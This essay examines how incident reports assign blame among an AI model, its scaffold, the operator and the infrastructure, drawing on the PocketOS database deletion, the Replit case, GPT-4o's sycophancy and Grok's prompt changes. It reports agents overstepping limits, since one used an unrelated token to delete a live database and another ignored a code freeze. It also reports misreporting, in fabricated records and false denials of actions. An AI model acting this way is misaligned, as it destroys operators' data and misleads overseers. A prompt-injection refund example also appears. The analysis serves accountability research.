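# Model, scaffold or operator: how AI incident reports decide what caused the harm

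## What it means to say a model, scaffold or operator caused an incident

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task over many steps, calling tools that read files, run commands or send messages. When an agent does damage, somebody has to write down why. That may be the company's engineers in a postmortem, a reporter, the editor of an incident database or sometimes a court.

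An AI incident report can attribute harm to the model, its developer, the scaffold, the operator or the infrastructure. The *model* is the trained network that takes in text and produces the next output, and its *developer* is the organisation that trained it. The *scaffold*, which many engineers call the harness, is the software around the model that builds its inputs, runs its tool calls and applies checks. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets the agent its task and decides what it may access. The *infrastructure* is the servers, networks, credentials, backups and outside services on which the agent runs or acts.

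Take an invented case. A bookkeeping firm asks an agent to free up space in its cloud storage. The agent lists the folders, finds one called "old_2019" and deletes it without opening it. The folder held the tax records of forty customers, and no copy exists. An investigator could blame:

- the model, which produced a delete command for a folder whose contents it had never read;
- the scaffold, which ran the command without asking anyone to confirm it;
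- the operator, which gave the agent write access to every folder when the job needed two;
- the infrastructure, which erased the files at once and kept nothing to restore.

All four statements are true. "AI deletes customers' tax records" and "Firm let AI loose on customers' tax records" would both be accurate headlines about the same incident, but the first would lead readers to blame the AI and the second would lead them to blame the firm.

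### One cycle of an agent

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and the basic cycle is common to agents generally.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the environment, the conversation so far and the new request.
2. The model turns that prompt into an output, which is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call.
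3. If the output requests a tool call, the scaffold runs it.
4. The scaffold appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of another tool call.

A model's delete command is only text until the scaffold executes it. Every destructive act by an agent therefore has at least two necessary parts, the model's output and the scaffold's execution of it, and different organisations may have built the model and the scaffold.

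Several parties shape even the prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's server writes the system message and sets the order of the opening items, while the software on the user's machine supplies the tool list and the instructions. The user's configuration files can add more. Codex also inserts a description of its sandbox, the restricted area in which commands run. But the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools that the user connects from elsewhere need their own guardrails. If the bookkeeping firm's agent had been Codex with a storage tool connected, the sandbox would not have applied to the deletion.

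Companies also differ on what counts as part of the scaffold. Cloudflare, which hosts agents for other companies, says a harness usually handles prompt construction, calls to the model, approval of tool calls and the saving of messages. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a design in which the harness never has credentials, because they stay in an outside vault and a separate proxy fetches them for each call. A stolen password would point to infrastructure in that design, but to the scaffold in systems where the harness holds credentials.

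| Part | Who usually controls it | Who usually holds the records |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Developer: training details, version history |
| System prompt | Developer, operator or both | Whoever wrote each portion; the scaffold's log may hold the assembled text |
| Scaffold | The agent's vendor, or an operator that built its own | The same party: tool calls, approvals, errors |
| Task and permissions | Operator | Operator: the request, account settings, who approved what |
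| Infrastructure | Outside providers and the operator | Provider: server logs, deletion times, backups |

These records may be missing when investigators need them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, reported that Anthropic by default stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. For such customers, Bolin explains, Codex sends the model's earlier reasoning back to the server in encrypted form with each request, and OpenAI keeps the key but not the data. The customer therefore holds reasoning it cannot read, and OpenAI can read that reasoning only when the customer sends it. Codex also replaces an overlong conversation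 with a shorter, partly encrypted substitute, so an investigator with the complete conversation may still lack the prompt that produced the harmful command.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single party can see every sign of harm. It calls for organisational records, such as approval pathways and changes made after deployment, as well as technical ones. In the bookkeeping case, the most informative document might be the email in which somebody agreed to full write access because setting up a narrower permission would have taken a morning.

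The agent's own messages are poor evidence of what it did. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models in 3,120 conversations in a simulated bank and scored them from the log of executed actions. In 26% of the episodes in which the agent broke a rule, it told the customer that it had not taken the action it had just taken, so anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis in which two language models judged the messages, with a human check.

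### Four questions that sound like one

"What caused it?" can mean which component acted last, what made the difference, who could have prevented the harm, or who should answer for it. Reports switch between these meanings, often within a sentence, and so do ordinary people. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, one participant assigned 35% of the fault to an AI system for deleting files, and added that it could do so only if the deployer's parameters allowed it. The participant was judging who should answer for the harm, but gave a reason that mixed what acted with what permitted the act.

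The order of events makes it easiest to establish which component acted last, but this is usually the least informative fact about an incident. In the invented case, the storage service acted last, and it did what it was built to do. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Shah argues that it is a mistake to blame the step that issued the refund, because that step only carried out a decision made at an earlier step.

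Deciding what made the difference means asking what would have happened otherwise. Lawyers use the *but-for* test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes as asking whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's action. The problem is that many causes of the same harm can pass this test. The *Educational note* on types of causes recounts that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed in 1976 that diseases arise from combinations of component causes that are sufficient only together. The lost tax records fit that pattern. The customers would still have their files if the command had not been run, the write access had not been granted, or a backup had existed.

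The but-for test can also miss real causes. Suppose a scheduled clean-up script was going to erase the same folder that evening. The customers would then have lost their files even without the agent, so the agent is not a cause under a mechanical reading of the test. Courts do not accept that result for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when one person's act does the harm before another's equally sufficient act can take effect, the law holds the first person liable and not the second. If two culpable people had instead erased the folder at the same moment, and either act would have been enough, both would be liable.

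A *contributing cause* is a factor without which the incident would have been less likely or less harmful. This definition is looser, but more useful for incidents with many parts. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the rulebook of the United Nations' civil aviation agency, defines contributing factors in much the same way, and includes acts, omissions, events and conditions. The lack of a confirmation step is a contributing cause because such a step might have saved the files, although a tired employee might have clicked "yes" anyway. IFALPA's *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports* (2023), a position paper from the international federation of airline pilots, goes further and asks investigators to drop the word "cause" altogether because it over-simplifies. That would prevent headlines that blame a single culprit, but a list of factors alone doesn't show which to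 fix first.

Each party could have prevented the harm in a different way. The bookkeeping firm could have narrowed the agent's access in minutes but could not have retrained the model. The developer could have trained the model to inspect a folder before deleting it, but had no idea the firm existed. The storage provider could have held deleted files for a week. A party that could have prevented the harm did not necessarily have a duty to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anglo-American law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm unless the person had a special status, had undertaken the task or had created the danger. Whether the provider is at fault for the missing copy depends largely on what it had promised.

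*Responsibility*, moral or legal, needs more than a causal link. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) sets out two common standards, each with a condition about control and a condition about knowledge. Under the intention standard, a party must have made a free and voluntary choice while actually aware of the relevant facts. Under the negligence standard, it is enough that the party caused the damage and that the consequence was reasonably foreseeable. The bookkeeping firm did not intend to lose the records and did not know what the agent was about to do, so it is not responsible under the intention standard, but it may well be under the negligence standard.

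Under ICAO's rules, identifying a cause or contributing factor does not imply fault or liability. The separation is harder in law, where a cause must pass the but-for test and also be "proximate", meaning close enough to the harm to count. *Proximate Cause Explained*, a law review essay, describes the old dispute over that word. Formalists treat proximity as a matter of fact, while realists think it is a disguised judgement about responsibility, and two realists suggested the name "responsible cause" instead. When an incident report names the model as "the" cause, readers should ask whether the writer means a factual claim or a judgement about responsibility.

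### The substitution test

Investigators can measure how much one component mattered by changing it, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the incident still happens. Model outputs vary from run to run, so they have to repeat the test and measure how often it happens. The invented rates below show the share of storage-cleaning tasks in which an agent deletes something it should not, for two models and two scaffolds. The permissive scaffold runs every command, while the restrictive one holds deletions for a human to approve.

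| Invented incident rates | Permissive scaffold | Restrictive scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 0.2% |
| Model B | 2% | 0.02% |

Suppose the incident happened with model A in the permissive scaffold, where the incident rate is 20%. The share of incidents that a change prevents is the drop in the rate divided by the original rate. Changing only the scaffold lowers the rate to 0.2%, which prevents (20 − 0.2) / 20, or 99%, of incidents. Changing only the model lowers the rate to 2%, which prevents 90%, so the two shares add up to 189%.

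The two percentages add up to more than 100% because both count the incidents that either change would have prevented. In 10,000 tasks, model A in the permissive scaffold causes 2,000 incidents. The new scaffold alone would prevent 1,980 of them (99%), the new model alone would prevent 1,800 (90%), and both together would prevent all but 2. If the combination prevents exactly the incidents that at least one change would have prevented alone, then 1,782 of the 2,000 were preventable by either change, 198 only by the scaffold and 18 only by the model.

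Epidemiologists encountered this problem long ago. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that the shares of a disease attributable to individual risk factors usually add up to more than 100%, because one heart attack may be attributable to both high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Attributing it to only one of them is often arbitrary.

People who must divide a bill will still want shares that add up to 100%, and several methods can produce them. One is the Shapley value, which averages what each change contributes over every order in which the changes could come. The new scaffold prevents 1,980 incidents if it comes first and 198 if it comes second, an average of 1,089. The new model averages 909, so the credit splits about 55 to 45. Scaling the 99% and 90% reductions down to total 100% gives 52 to 48. Comparing the reductions in powers of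 ten, a hundredfold for the scaffold and tenfold for the model, gives 67 to 33. All three splits come from the same four rates, and no further evidence about the incidents would show which is right. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each party, harm and dimension of responsibility, with weights that reflect how much each dimension matters. Such a scheme could let others inspect how responsibility was divided, but somebody would still have to choose the weights, and that choice is a judgement about who should answer for the harm.

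With these invented rates, a firm stuck with model A should change its scaffold first. Model A is still ten times as dangerous as model B in either scaffold, so the 99% does not make it blameless. A developer whose model runs inside thousands of scaffolds it does not control has good reason to fix the model, even if each customer would gain more from a better scaffold. Levine argues that a figure for preventable harm means little until someone names a specific intervention that would prevent it. Changing "the model" could mean replacing A with B, retraining A or rewriting its instructions, and each would give a different figure.

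### What real substitutions have found

In the invented table the restrictive scaffold helps both models by the same factor, but real scaffolds may help some models more than others. Huyut ran each of four models inside five scaffolds on the same 156 banking cases. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% with the worst scaffold to 92.1% with the best. The gap between best and worst scaffold was 1.9 percentage points for one model, too small to distinguish from chance, and 11.5 points for another. That second model ranked first of the four when a reviewer checked each action and last when it had to search for the bank's policy instead of having it in the prompt. The test of whether scaffold effects differ between models fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), so the pattern is only suggestive.

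The same experiment shows that a substitution test can mislead, because it covers only the substitutes somebody tried. Rules that required counting days, such as a 14-day right to withdraw from a loan, failed in all five scaffolds. Huyut concludes that no scaffold repairs a rule the model cannot compute, but none of the five counted the days in ordinary code and gave the model the result.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found a smaller average effect across 60,112 scored answers from six models. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But one scaffold, which splits a question into pieces for separate model calls, had large effects on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. This was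 partly because the scaffold left the multiple-choice options out of most of the pieces, which changed the question.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) found a different split on medical tasks. Across five models and 8,025 runs, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in outcomes, the scaffold for 12%, the particular pairing of the two for 12%, and run-to-run variation for 18%. These shares add up to 100% because they divide the spread of scores among the systems tested, not the blame. The model's share depends on which models were tested, and would have been smaller if the experimenters had picked five nearly identical ones.

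Rates like these describe populations, but an incident report has to explain one event. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that an investigator who only reads the finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The investigator has to restore the agent's state at a chosen moment, change only the suspected factor, and run the agent from there. Resampling, which re-runs the model from a recorded point, is one form of this. Restoring the state exactly is difficult. In their test of 24 saved states, the copies restored from each state agreed perfectly with one another but departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases, and in 20 of 24 when simulated tools failed more often, because the saved state left out the position of a random-number generator.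 The test used no language model and the final grades never changed, so it shows that replays can mislead but doesn't measure how often they do.

Researchers also differ on what a successful replay proves. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements turns failure into success. This standard is generous, since a great many steps would qualify given enough ingenious replacements. Shah points out that when two steps in a run cause a failure only jointly, each looks fully responsible if the other is kept bad, so their effects sum to roughly 200%, as they did for the scaffold and the model.

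### Senses of agency

Incident reports also differ in how much they claim when they call a system an agent that "did" something, and the difference mostly goes unnoticed. In the weakest sense, an agent is anything that produces an action, including the storage service or a scheduled script. A stronger sense requires the action to vary with circumstances, as when the bookkeeping agent singled out one folder, apparently because of a name, and left others alone. A still stronger sense requires the flexible pursuit of a goal, where a system that meets an obstacle reaches the same end by another route. The bookkeeping agent would have shown this kind of agency if the scaffold had refused the delete command and the agent had then moved the folder to a temporary directory that empties itself overnight. None of these behaviours settles whether a system is a moral agent, meaning one that can understand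 reasons and be answerable for its conduct.

An investigator can test for flexible pursuit by changing the obstacles and watching what the system does, without deciding whether it has a mind. Ezell and colleagues likewise use the term "cognitive errors" for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming human-like mental states. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated the causal role and blame of both the human user and the AI differently when the AI was described as having medium rather than low agency, but their ratings of the developer did not change.

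Under a legal doctrine described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later act cuts off an earlier wrongdoer's liability only if a responsible human being performed it voluntarily and with serious culpability, usually intent. A natural event does so only if it is abnormally large. A model's output fits neither description well, so an operator would have difficulty escaping liability under this doctrine by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

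Flexible pursuit is the sense that matters for prevention. The restrictive scaffold's 99% in the invented table comes from holding delete commands for approval. The same scaffold would prevent fewer incidents with a model that works around a refusal by finding the self-emptying directory, so the figure measured with model A would not apply to that model.

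## The PocketOS database deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. The agent's scaffold was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, and its model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS was the operator, and Railway, a cloud hosting firm, provided the infrastructure that held the database. Of these four companies, PocketOS and Railway published their own accounts.

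### What the agent did

Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the events on X the next day as the founder of PocketOS. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway and printed the same command. Together they give this sequence:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when its credentials failed to match.
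2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The request contained the command `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume.
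5. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. The volume held the live data, and its backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds, by Crane's account. Aquino (2026) interviewed Crane for IBM in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* and reported that Crane was watching the screen at the time. He understood what had happened only when text messages about systems going down began to arrive.

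Neither account explains why a staging task deleted a production volume. When Crane asked the agent afterwards, it replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared a volume ID. Aquino reported instead that the volume had the same *name* in both. If staging and production shared one volume, PocketOS's setup was partly to blame, but if they had separate volumes with the same name, the agent picked the wrong ID. The agent's log would show where the ID came from, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab included it.

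### What Railway recovered

On Saturday PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Customers of the rental firms were arriving to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

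Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back, Good Morning America reported. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. PC Gamer reported only that Railway had recovered "a more recent backup", which could mean that the last few entries were missing. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but did not specify which copy Railway had used. The evidence therefore best supports describing the harm as about two days without current data and a lot of manual work, with little or no permanent loss.

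### The case against the model

Nobody asked the agent to delete anything. When its credentials failed, it could have stopped and told Crane. Instead, it pursued its goal flexibly, finding a credential meant for another purpose and using it to irreversibly delete the volume without checking what the volume contained.

Anthropic seems not to have replied, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either Anthropic or Cursor by the time the data was restored. Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post and asked readers to see the event as "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He stressed that PocketOS was paying for the best model on the market, which defends the company against a charge of skimping on the model but isn't evidence of how the model behaved.

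Arthur, a third party, argues in *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug* that none of the underlying failures here were the model's, and that each of nine listed incidents had a fix that didn't require a better model. The second claim may well be right, but it doesn't establish the first, because a model that reported the mismatch and waited would not have deleted the database, even with the token in that file.

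Crane, Abdelwahab and Arthur don't report putting Claude Opus 4.6 back in the same situation, or trying another model there, so their accounts don't show how often this happens. If Claude looked for a spare token in half of such runs, Anthropic would have a serious fault to fix. If it did so in one run in ten thousand, that would point more towards the systems that let a single bad output do so much damage.

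### The case against Cursor's scaffold

Cursor's software ran the command. According to the Cursor documentation Crane quoted, "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that could destroy a production environment, and people should approve privileged operations. He also listed earlier complaints. In one case, an agent deleted files after the user typed an instruction not to run anything. In December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug there in Plan Mode, which is meant to keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves.

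Crane did not mention whether PocketOS had approval prompts switched on, and the case against Cursor depends heavily on this. If the prompts were on and Cursor skipped them, the scaffold was defective. If PocketOS had turned them off to let the agent work uninterrupted, much of the blame moves to the operator. The two safeguards Crane said had failed were both written instructions, one set from Cursor and the other from PocketOS. Neither could block a command by itself, as Crane recognised when he called system prompts "advisory".

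A command filter might still have missed the deletion. The agent used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, and the destructive part was a single word inside the request. A filter that looked for file deletions would have let it through. To catch it, Cursor would have had to hold every request that could change a hosting account until a person approved it. That would have prevented the loss if Crane had read the approval prompt carefully, but it would also have interrupted routine work much more often.

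Arthur suggests another fault in the scaffold. Cursor summarises long conversations to shorten them, and Arthur argues that a summary had reduced the safety rules to a loose paraphrase by the time the agent acted. The agent later quoted a rule word for word, but this suggests only that it had the text when it answered Crane. Testing Arthur's explanation would require the exact prompt from just before the deletion.

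### The case against PocketOS

PocketOS created the token, left it where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab added that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest of the four kinds of access Railway offered.

Crane replied that nothing in the process of creating the token warned him of this, and that PocketOS would never have stored it if he had known. PC Gamer reported that when someone objected that he was blaming everyone but his own company, he compared himself to a driver who has paid for airbags that turn out not to exist.

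Crane and Railway contradict each other about the tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively gives full control, while Abdelwahab listed narrower ones, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment such as staging. But those limits restrict where a token works, and Crane complained mainly about what it can do there. Custom domains usually belong to the live service, so a token for managing them would probably have needed access to production. Even a token limited to production might therefore have been able to delete the production volume. Railway's fourth kind of access allowed finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

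PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by keeping the token out of any file the agent could open. A daily backup with a second provider would not have prevented it, but would have cut the gap in the records from three months to a day. The backup is the weakest point in Crane's defence, because a failed disk or an employee's mistake could have caused the same loss with no AI involved.

### The case against Railway

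Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. When a customer, sungkhum, asked about the incident in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the company replied that every website deletion already had a grace period and that the API call had lacked one. Railway had therefore known how to make deletion reversible for some time before April.

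Railway's explanation changed within days. By Crane's account, chief executive Jake Cooper first replied on X that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". In a later post, Abdelwahab presented the API as having worked as designed, because the request carried a valid token and Railway treated it like a request from any customer's script. Abdelwahab also conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API and the backups.

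That delay is the best-supported change, because the website offers a rough substitution test: the same customer could reverse a deletion of the same volume if it was made by one route but not the other. With the delay, PocketOS would still have gone offline until somebody pressed "undo", but would not have spent a weekend reconstructing bookings. The delay also works whatever the model outputs, and it protects customers from deletions by their own scripts and employees.

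Railway's new service for connecting AI agents to its platform was not a cause of the deletion, although Crane criticised the company for promoting it. The agent never used the service and instead sent an ordinary web request, which any program with the token could have sent.

### How the story changed

Although Crane's account was mostly about Cursor and Railway, the headlines were mostly about the AI. The AI Incident Database's record of the case, *Incident 1469*, is based on three news reports, and all three headlines describe an AI or an AI agent deleting the database. Two name Claude and none names Railway. Crane was partly responsible for this emphasis, since his own title led with the agent and its "confession".

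The confession is the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the database. Crane presented it as "the agent on the record, in writing" and used it mainly against Cursor, as proof that the agent had ignored its safety rules. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, portrayed it as an apology, but the text Crane published doesn't contain one. PC Gamer's headline said the AI "cheerfully" admitted its violations, but the text isn't cheerful.

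The answer also overstates the rule it cites. It quotes an instruction never to run destructive *git* commands (git is a tool programmers use to track changes to code), then argues that deleting a database is far worse. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported the instruction as a ban on destructive commands in general. PocketOS's project rules may have contained such a ban, but Crane did not print one. The text he did print shows that the agent ignored a rule against guessing and the obvious intent of a rule about git. The answer needs to be checked against the log, like an agent's other messages.

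Other changes moved the blame from one company to another. Mallett described Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", although elsewhere the same article correctly calls it a separate tool powered by Anthropic's model. A reader who believed the first description would hold Anthropic responsible for Cursor's approval prompts as well as the model.

By September, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) was describing the token as an AWS key, a credential for Amazon's cloud service. In Smith's version, the agent deleted the database, then "went looking for the backups" and deleted those too. Crane described a single request that removed both, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Smith's retelling leaves out Railway and makes a flaw in the infrastructure look like a second deliberate act by the agent. Smith then writes that products from AppViewX, a security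 firm whose chief executive he interviewed, would have flagged the AWS key or blocked the deletion. That may be true of an AWS key, but PocketOS's token was for Railway.

Some reports blamed PocketOS more than the evidence supports. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that the company was using the agent on live infrastructure, but Crane had described a staging task. The Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the developer gave the model access to production and that the agent deleted "production code". PocketOS did leave a token with production access where the agent could reach it, but by Crane's account nobody at the company knew what the token could do. The agent deleted stored data rather than code. Code is usually much easier to replace because programmers keep copies on their own machines.

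AI Tools Weekly's *The Cursor AI Incident* merged details from two incidents. It dated the deletion to 29 April and said it happened during a "code and action freeze", a detail from the previous year's Replit case. It also reported more than 1,200 affected executives, who do not appear in Crane's account.

Even the length of the outage is doubtful. Mallett gave it as 30 hours, as did the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor. But that was how long Crane had been waiting for an answer from Railway when he wrote his post. His customers were already working from the old backup by then, and the missing data did not return until the next day. The OECD entry also recorded "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery, and classified PocketOS as real estate, perhaps because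 its customers are in the "rental" business.

### Replit and the Swedish television series

In July 2025 SaaStr, a media and events business for people who run software companies, was using a coding agent from Replit, an online platform for building software. The agent deleted the production database despite a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing in the live system. According to Arthur, it then generated about 4,000 fake user records to cover the damage. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company later separated test databases from live ones and added a one-click restore. Arthur argues that the agent's write access to production was "the entire incident". That access explains how the deletion was possible, but not why the model produced the command despite the freeze or why it invented the records. Replit was also better placed to respond than anyone in the PocketOS case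 because it ran both the agent and the underlying platform, whereas Railway could change its API but not Cursor's approval prompts.

The second comparison may not have involved an AI. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The same day, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) stated in its headline that an AI agent had deleted the series, although the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a "technical failure". Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) framed the claim as a question. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, at first told *Aftonbladet* that the cause was unclear and that the big problem was a backup that had not worked. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes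 an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reported on 15 October that TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor" at the production company, "not AI". The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again and TV4 moved the premiere from November to 2027.

Gil's headline still named an AI agent, although the article included TV4's finding. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, was more inconsistent, blaming human error in the subheading and an AI agent in the article. Prada introduced the story as a repeat of the PocketOS case and claimed that the agent in that case had deleted "the code that made the business run". On 19 October Priestley (2026) put the denial in the headline, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4's finding is better evidence than the anonymous claim because it came from a named broadcaster after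 an investigation. But it is much weaker than the evidence about PocketOS, where the customer and the hosting firm published the same command despite disagreeing about a good deal.

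## Four company explanations of AI failures

Crane and Railway each held part of the record of the PocketOS deletion, so readers could compare their accounts. In each of the next four cases, one company held nearly all the records and wrote its own explanation. OpenAI blamed its training, xAI blamed instructions and code around its model, Anthropic blamed its servers, and Amazon blamed a user.

Each company had something to gain from its explanation. A self-serving explanation can still be true, but the company's statement alone is weak evidence for it. Suppose a reader thinks a fault is equally likely to lie in a company's servers or in its model, and expects the company to blame the servers 90% of the time when they are at fault and 60% of the time when they aren't. If the company blames its servers, the reader's confidence in that explanation should rise only from 50% to 60%. Evidence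 that would be hard to produce if the explanation were false, such as a few lines of code that reproduce the bug, can raise it much further.

### Training: the flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

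In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) he compared OpenAI's longer account of 2 May to a good postmortem of an outage.

According to the longer account, OpenAI trains these updates by fine-tuning a base model on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

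OpenAI also suspected changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed when combined. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The rollback was a substitution test of the whole update. OpenAI put the old model back and reported more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery. But the rollback removed all the changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change, and it reported no such runs. The thumbs data is therefore only a plausible cause.

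Outsiders first suspected the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to a prompt change that might have been responsible. The guess was reasonable because the prompt was the part outsiders could see. OpenAI edited the prompt late on the Sunday night to reduce the harm while it prepared the rollback. Even if the edit helped, that wouldn't mean the prompt had caused the problem, because an instruction not to flatter can partly offset flattery learned in training.

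OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the results of its other automated tests looked good. A small number of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If training had taught the model to win approval at the expense of candour, its ratings would have improved.

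Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial results were good, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The release decision was therefore a contributing cause along with the training, since holding the model back would have kept it from most users even with the same training.

Users could see the flattery begin and end in their own conversations, but they couldn't inspect the reward signals or the testers' notes. OpenAI's admission that it had overruled its testers is more credible because the company had little to gain from making it. Its explanation of the training makes the company look better, since a well-meant attempt to listen to users is easier to forgive than an attempt to keep them coming back. OpenAI didn't disclose how much weight it had given the new signal, which would help outsiders judge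 whether it was trying to listen to users or keep them coming back.

### System prompt and surrounding code: Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on X, the social network that xAI also owns. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In an example given by VentureBeat, it was answering a question about why business software is hard to replace.

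xAI responded that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, there had been "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had got around xAI's review process. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

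"Unauthorized" describes who had permission, but not what the model contributed. xAI didn't publish the added text, and at least two kinds of text would fit its description. If the prompt told Grok to raise the topic in every reply, the model did as instructed. If the prompt only told Grok what to answer when someone asked about South Africa, the model misapplied it to questions about software, and its training was partly at fault. The replies might have helped show which it was, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that someone had deleted many of them.

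Readers learn even less from the phrase about the company's controls. xAI didn't say how the person who made the change avoided review, or whether the review was a technical barrier or just a rule that people were supposed to follow. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributed the change to an employee, but xAI's statement doesn't identify anyone. Grok's own reply about a "rogue employee" isn't evidence of who made the change, although reporters often treat such replies as confessions or apologies.

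A similar incident had happened in February. Users reading Grok's prompt, which was then publicly visible, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said he wished the employee had asked for confirmation first. VentureBeat quoted a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, asking whether people could really change the prompt without review.

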